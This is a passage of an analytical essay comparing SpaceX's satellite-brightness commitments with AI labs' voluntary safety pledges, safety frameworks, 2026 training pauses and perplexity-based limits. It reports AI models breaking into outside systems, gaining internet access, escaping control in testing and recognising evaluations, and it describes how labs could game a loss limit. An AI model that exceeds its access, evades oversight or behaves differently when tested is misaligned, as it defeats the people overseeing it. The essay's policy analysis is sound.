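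The radiators that cool data centres also glow in infrared light, which the limit doesn't cover, and there is no widely accepted standard for how much is too much. SpaceX offered to develop guidelines with the NSF, modelled on what it called the successful framework for magnitude 7, although its Starlink satellites still miss that target on average.

In April the American Astronomical Society (AAS) expanded on its objection that a very large fleet would do harm even at magnitude 7. Starcloud had played down crowding in orbit because its satellites would take up so little space. SpaceX makes the same argument, calculating that its fleet would occupy 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. The AAS replied to Starcloud that one streak also covers very little of a Rubin image, but "small individual impacts do not equal small aggregate impacts". It compared Starcloud's reasoning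 to telling racing drivers not to worry about crashes because their cars cover so little of the track. Hainaut's figures support the point about images, since one trail causes a loss of little more than 1% for the Paranal camera but several in every exposure become a serious problem.

Starcloud's satellites would follow the line between day and night to stay in sunlight, and the American Astronomical Society expects many observatories to see them lit up all night. Half of Starmind would use similar orbits, but Hainaut expects those satellites to be above the horizon only in twilight. The society's claim needs qualifying because visibility depends on latitude and season. Near the poles in summer, the line between day and night is never far away, while from Chile the satellites would set fairly early. Hainaut simplified his simulation by spreading the Starmind satellites in these orbits over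 ordinary ones, so he probably overstates the losses late in the night and understates them in twilight.

### A smaller share of a larger fleet

A simple sum shows how growth can outweigh better design. Starlink has about 11,000 satellites, according to Grossman (2026), in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*, and the Ontario survey found that its satellites exceeded the brightness limit on at least a quarter of possible passes. For OneWeb, the best performer, the figure was about 6%. Suppose Starmind did as well as OneWeb:

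- Starlink: 25% × 11,000 = 2,750 satellites that are too bright
- Starmind: 6% × 1,000,000 = 60,000 satellites that are too bright

Starmind's satellites would exceed the brightness limit a quarter as often, but about 22 times as many would be too bright. To keep the number of satellites over the limit at 2,750, SpaceX would have to hold their share below 0.3%, or about one satellite in 360.

The sum assumes that both fleets use the same orbits and that observers see each satellite equally often. It also treats a share of passes as if it were a share of satellites. But Starmind's satellites would fly higher than Starlink's and stay in sunlight longer. In Hainaut's simulation, the million data centres outnumber the 64,526 internet satellites by 15 to 1, but because of their orbits, the data centres are 30 times as dense low in the sky and 64 times as dense overhead an hour and a half after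 sunset. The sum therefore probably understates the difference early in the night. It may overstate it around midnight, when many of the satellites that follow the line between day and night would have set.

Both percentages are also minimums, and there is no evidence yet that a data centre with large solar arrays and radiators could match OneWeb.

### Limiting the total

The brightness limit applies to each satellite, so every operator could meet it while the total damage kept growing. No operator can solve this problem by improving its own design, and none has much reason to launch fewer satellites if its rivals will launch more. The rules on orbital debris have a similar gap. The FCC asked for comments in 2020 on the combined collision risk of large fleets, but it had adopted no rule by July 2026.

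Astronomers have suggested several ways to deal with the total number of satellites. Hainaut's proposed ceiling is the most specific. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject Starcloud's application, or at least to wait for an independently verified study of the whole fleet's effects. ESO wants international bodies to assess projects of this size, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Impact astronomy, pollute the atmosphere, risk major collisions* (2026). It acknowledged that SpaceX and others were dimming their satellites, but said there would be more streaks than astronomers could mitigate.

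A cap would have drawbacks. Todd (2026), in *This is one hour of satellite trails over the world's darkest sky*, points out that satellites have brought internet access to remote communities that had none. SpaceX argues that data centres in orbit would ease the strain on power grids and save the water used to cool computers on the ground. These benefits are a good reason not to set a cap too low, but they don't show that anyone needs a million satellites.

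Sharing out the places under a cap fairly would also be hard. SpaceX already controls about two-thirds of active satellites, according to a report in the Independent that Grossman quotes. If places went to whoever launched first, a cap would protect SpaceX from competitors and shut out countries that have no fleets yet. And no international body can impose a cap, since the UN's space committee works by consensus.

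A limit on the number of satellites would also treat one of AST's satellites the same as one of OneWeb's. Regulators could instead limit the total damage, for example the share of an image that all satellites together may spoil, and give each operator part of that allowance. An operator with fainter satellites could then fly more of them. The ITU's recommended thresholds for radio astronomy, which cover the combined power from a fleet, are a partial precedent. For reflected light, governments would first have to agree on which telescopes to protect and how to measure the damage, and then on how to divide the allowance.

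The case for a cap is weaker if most of the proposed satellites never fly. Kothari (2026), in *FCC authorizes SpaceX Starmind system of up to 1 million satellites*, stresses that the FCC approved a regulatory pathway, not an existing fleet. Amazon told the FCC that SpaceX was unlikely to deploy the fleet. A US Government Accountability Office report and a Columbia University paper also warned of obstacles to deployment, according to *Astronomers push back as SpaceX wins licence* (2026). The schedule is another reason for doubt, because to go from half the fleet in November 2038 to all of it in November 2040, SpaceX would have to add about 10,000 satellites every two weeks, roughly the total it was operating in March 2026.

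SpaceX also promised to start with far fewer satellites than its licence allows and to check their effects on the atmosphere before adding more. It didn't say how many it would start with or what result would make it stop, and it made no similar promise about telescopes. Even if SpaceX never comes close to a million satellites, the licence requires a tenth of the fleet by November 2035, and those 100,000 would reach Hainaut's ceiling on their own.

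## What AI labs have promised and how much they have done

AI companies made their first major safety promises to a government in July 2023, four years after the first Starlink launch. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the White House had asked for. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. These promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

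Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found much of the commitments' wording vague. At first, in July 2023, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover a new model that was slightly weaker. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

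Companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others later brought the total to 20. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk back below that level. But each company chooses its own threshold, so one that sets it high enough may never have to stop.

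Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the Seoul pledge but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary pledges. Four developers had agreed at the earlier Bletchley Park summit in England to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. As of late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

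The Seoul pledge made frontier safety frameworks standard in the industry. These are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023. By late 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still had none, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

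The twelve existing frameworks commit their companies to less than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%. The frameworks' wording is also often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept its commitments, which is a more serious problem than the low scores, since those may be natural in a young industry.

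### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the commitments were already a better fit for the early signers' business. If so, those companies earned part of their score for things they would have done anyway, much as SpaceX's agreement with the NSF mostly described what SpaceX was already doing.

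Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if only five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators.) Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting insider threats. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%, which is harder to excuse because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

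A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a lab has good reason to keep some of its security measures secret. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

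Scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them didn't make models that produce either and automatically got full scores. The eight that did averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but such reporting also serves as advertising.

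### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a US think tank on AI safety, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six areas and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

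No company did better than a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Chinese lab DeepSeek, the French lab Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI all failed. The highest grade for existential safety, which concerns preventing catastrophic loss of control, was a C-.

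The same three labs lead both this index and the White House study, though in a different order. Both methods reward companies for publishing more, which makes the agreement less reassuring. eWeek warns that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Some reviewers have firm views, and one runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

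The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line. Anyone can check this by comparing the documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

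Outsiders can't tell from published policies whether staff ran a promised test properly or what executives did with a worrying result. Someone has to look inside the company to find out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advocates rigorous third-party assessment of labs' safety and security practices.

### Frameworks that grew weaker

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how seven companies' frameworks have changed since the companies first published them. It compared successive versions, commitment by commitment, and checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision. It didn't test whether the companies had obeyed their frameworks.

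About three-quarters of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The table's last column gives the share of all changes, including additions, that a reader could not clearly identify from the company's account.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
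| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

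Companies also failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the usual rate as an example in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It dropped the number in a later version, while saying in the announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. In the next version, it left only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and it didn't mention this change in any of the twelve items in the changelog.

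The 75% figure leaves out additions. Weakenings make up just under half of all the changes when additions are included. A simple count also treats a minor rewording the same as the loss of a promise to pause. Some loosening may even improve safety. Anthropic, for example, extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because three months had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

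Claude, Anthropic's own model, did most of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, they put the share of weakenings at 77% and 78%, compared with Zhu's 85%. All the models came from one company, so they could make the same errors. The coding doesn't seem biased towards Anthropic, though, since the company's February 2026 rewrite has the most weakenings in the table.

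### Promises tied to rivals' behaviour

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model, and that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would make any such change cautiously, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*.

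The clause has some logic, because withholding a model prevents less harm if its dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others, and a second source of a dangerous tool can still make it cheaper or easier to get.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. The new policy removed that language. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which Anthropic had listed among its own future commitments, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

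Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives the company's reason, which is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

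Anthropic's strongest commitments under the policy now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will match their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The most likely situation falls between these two, with several labs close together and at least one of them careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause.

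How much was lost depends on how firm the old promise was. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he admits that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. Anthropic had not corrected that impression, so people who relied on the promise had reason to feel misled.

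Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first and then became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's own risk assessments less trustworthy when nobody else checks them.

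But they also explain why the pause commitment was useful even if Anthropic might have broken it. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have publicly breached the commitment, damaging the company's reputation and perhaps prompting regulators to respond. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. A report in which the company admits high risk but justifies the release would get much less attention.

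Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and added new forms of disclosure. It now publishes a list of safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months that covers some models it uses only internally. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. In July Anthropic narrowed access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, though it now has to disclose when it removes something from the public version.

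### Costly steps in 2026

In 2026, labs also made decisions that sacrificed time, money or performance. In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months. It probably cost Anthropic sales, though it also drew attention to the model's power.

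OpenAI first paused training after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also couldn't rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. On 18 August it said that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping on hold its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It said the new safeguards had come at "great cost", according to Fortune (2026). Experts cited by Fortune estimated that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the continuing expense.

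A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's framework did affect the company's actions. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI may have needed better rules for a new situation, but it was also changing the policy just as the policy began to restrict it.

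Anthropic took the opposite position that August, arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. The comparison suggests that a company's published policy and its grade on an index are poor guides to which lab will pause first. It doesn't show that OpenAI had become the safer company, because OpenAI was responding to a break-in by its own model.

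Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot later published the model's weights. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out many of its safeguards, so leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that remain after release. The protection was modest, because the model still scored far higher than the previous one, which had scored 33%. Moonshot took this step although it was not among the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul.

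In all these cases the danger was hacking or a model's access to outside systems, and engineers could measure the model's ability or had just seen the damage. The companies decided for themselves how long to wait and when it was safe to continue. These cases are good evidence that labs will accept a delay of weeks or a couple of months after a clear warning. None of them shows whether a lab would stop for a year, while its rivals carried on, because of a danger that was still uncertain.

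### Laws built on the labs' own frameworks

California and the European Union have turned part of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days, and to report regularly on catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund say the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

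An EU code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must maintain a safety framework and assess it at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

These rules make it harder to abandon a framework, but a company can still loosen many of its commitments and meet the duty to explain the revision. Zhu found no sign that companies became more open about changes after SB 53 took effect. Readers could not clearly identify 60% of the changes from the company's account in the three revisions completed before 2026, compared with 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. Zhu proposes that regulators require companies to list every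 material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Labs have also begun to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally. Separating the two kinds of commitment makes the legal duties clearer, but it may let a lab weaken its more ambitious promises without changing the document it shows to regulators. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders can't check its description of what changed.

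The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump said in early November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### When labs ask for binding rules

Some of the labs that loosened their promises now want governments to regulate them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

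Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September and published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

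David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, for example by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to comply. In October he had made a more specific objection to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

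Other critics want regulation but don't trust the labs to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for profit makes the dangers worse. But he objects that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

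The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against some of these proposals than others. A fixed limit on computing power could burden smaller companies as they grow, while Anthropic already has the staff to comply. A compulsory wait after building a much stronger model would first affect the leading companies, including Anthropic. Outside testing and government power to block training would also restrict the labs that proposed them, provided the government chose the testers and set the standard. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason for others to write the details, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

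A company also risks little by calling for regulation while the government is unlikely to agree. The AI Safety Index found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, though its evidence predates OpenAI's September appeal. Anthropic's position is at least consistent with its reason for dropping the pause commitment, because a law could bind all the developers whose behaviour Anthropic says it can't control. Williams and Freund argued that by this logic the company should have been pushing harder for strong rules. Anthropic has since made proposals that partly address this criticism.

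### SpaceX as an AI developer

SpaceX now operates in both the satellite and AI industries. Musk's AI company, xAI, has become SpaceXAI, according to MITSMR Middle East, and Epoch AI lists the company's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee as SpaceX's. Most published assessments still use the name xAI.

xAI's safety record is among the weakest of the large developers, although SpaceX has been the most cooperative satellite operator. xAI did not sign the White House commitments. It published a framework after the Seoul summit but gave no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. In the AI Safety Index it fell from fourth place to seventh in 2026, with a score of 0.65 out of 4. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold, so the thresholds don't bind the company in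 practice.

Some of this record dates from before xAI took SpaceX's name. A lack of published evidence counts against a company regardless of what it does in private. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September call for slower AI development, according to Karpf. When xAI revised its framework three months earlier, it weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments and strengthened ten.

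## Where the comparison between satellites and AI holds and where it fails

The contrast between SpaceX and xAI suggests that a company's willingness to keep voluntary promises depends partly on its industry. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two companies developed separately under different managers.

Astronomers had three advantages in dealing with SpaceX. They could measure the harm themselves, they agreed on a numerical target, and SpaceX could meet many of their requests and still sell internet access. Where people outside the AI labs have the same advantages, the satellite record is a reason to expect the labs to keep their promises.

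### What outsiders can check

An operator can't hide how bright its satellites are. Astronomers didn't need SpaceX's permission to measure Starlink satellites, though they still disagree about how often the satellites exceed the brightness limit.

Outsiders can test an AI model once a lab releases it, and they can compare successive versions of a safety framework. They can't watch a training run, see how staff use an unreleased model or check who has access to its weights. The public often learns about problems late. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026), California's attorney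 general alleges in a lawsuit filed on 16 November that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. If that figure is right, nobody outside the company could have counted the failures as they happened.

A satellite also reflects the same amount of light whether or not a camera is pointing at it. An operator could turn its satellites to dim them only when they passed over famous observatories, but amateurs elsewhere would notice. AI models are harder to test because some show signs of recognising a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, describes more such signs than in the previous model. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than in ordinary use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than a good brightness measurement.

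Radio leakage is the part of the satellite record that most resembles AI. Astronomers needed a large radio telescope to detect it, and by the time they published the first measurements, SpaceX was already launching satellites that leaked far more. The satellite record therefore gives much less reason to rely on voluntary commitments when outsiders can't easily see the harm.

Outside evaluators could narrow this gap. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. How much the accord helps will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it.

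### The dispute over a shared number

The brightness limit has a physical basis, and anyone can apply it to any company's satellites. Each AI lab, however, writes its own danger thresholds and can revise them.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a yardstick that all labs could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. To score it, researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to each fragment that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all N fragments:

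loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that predicted every fragment with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code that they weren't trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this test, or a perplexity of 2.7, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief.

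Pachocki wants labs to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki admits that the figures OpenAI published show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

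Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback is that loss measures a model only as it stands at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. Labs then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss, as three of OpenAI's models illustrate.

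| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |

The Rupture Brief gives the figures for GPT-4o and o1, and Lorica gives those for o3. A limit on loss would have treated the three models alike. Kaplan expects labs facing such a limit to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

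Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the leading closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov stresses they may not, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

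Kaplan also objects that labs could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any fragment containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. Anyone would notice that, but a lab could instead make its model give one fragment in a hundred a probability about 22,000 times (e^10) too low. This would raise the loss by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so a model with a loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.80. Larsen and colleagues say auditors might have to read a lab's training algorithms and data to catch such tricks. SpaceX has no equivalent trick, because a satellite measures fainter only if it sends less light towards the observer.

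Labs also measure loss on different code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's scores directly with Anthropic's. This is probably the easiest problem to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that labs divide text into fragments differently, which also affects the scores.

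The speed of progress leaves little time to settle these questions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects the next major advance in abilities, would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The astronomers and SpaceX held the workshop that produced their limit 13 months after the first launch. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data.

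More fundamentally, nobody knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous. People found the magnitude 7 limit persuasive because it marked the point where a particular kind of damage became repairable. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki himself lists the lack of a connection to practical tests as one of his proposal's weaknesses.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their essay doesn't give a first limit, specify who would check that labs obeyed it, or set a penalty. SpaceX's 2022 agreement with the NSF also lacked a penalty and a way to check compliance, but it did include a number.

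Larsen and colleagues would still like labs to adopt a perplexity limit and improve it over time, much as astronomers tightened the brightness limit for low orbits a year after first publishing it. Their main worry, which Kaplan shares, is that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using, so a lab that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Until labs agree on a number, outsiders will find it harder to show that a lab has broken its promise than astronomers did with SpaceX.

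### What keeping the promise costs

SpaceX gave up some electrical power and spent years on engineering to dim its satellites, but it dropped the visor when the visor blocked its laser links. Many AI safeguards involve a similar compromise. A lab can filter requests, monitor its agents or leave dangerous material out of the training data, and still sell the model. The satellite record is fairly encouraging for safeguards of this kind, because a large company accepted moderate sacrifices for years without a law requiring them.

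Other AI promises are more demanding. A lab that promises not to develop or release a dangerous model is promising to withhold its product. The nearest satellite equivalent would be a promise to launch fewer satellites, which the astronomers stopped asking for within six months. SpaceX's record therefore can't show whether a lab would keep a promise not to develop or release a model.

There is also some evidence from AI itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused some of its training in August 2026. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports Altman saying that the shift would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real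 competitive cost". That pause lasted 11 days, though, and a promise to stop could require a lab to wait much longer.

### How easily each industry can undo a mistake

A typical satellite in low orbit lasts five to seven years, and American rules require operators to bring it down within five years of the end of its mission, according to DarkSky's *Seven years of megaconstellations*. If companies stopped launching, most of the satellites would be gone in little more than a decade. Operators can also improve their designs each time they replace a satellite. SpaceX launched several redesigns in less than four years, although Panluek and Iwanoczko argue that a fleet's design is frozen for a decade or more once it is in orbit.

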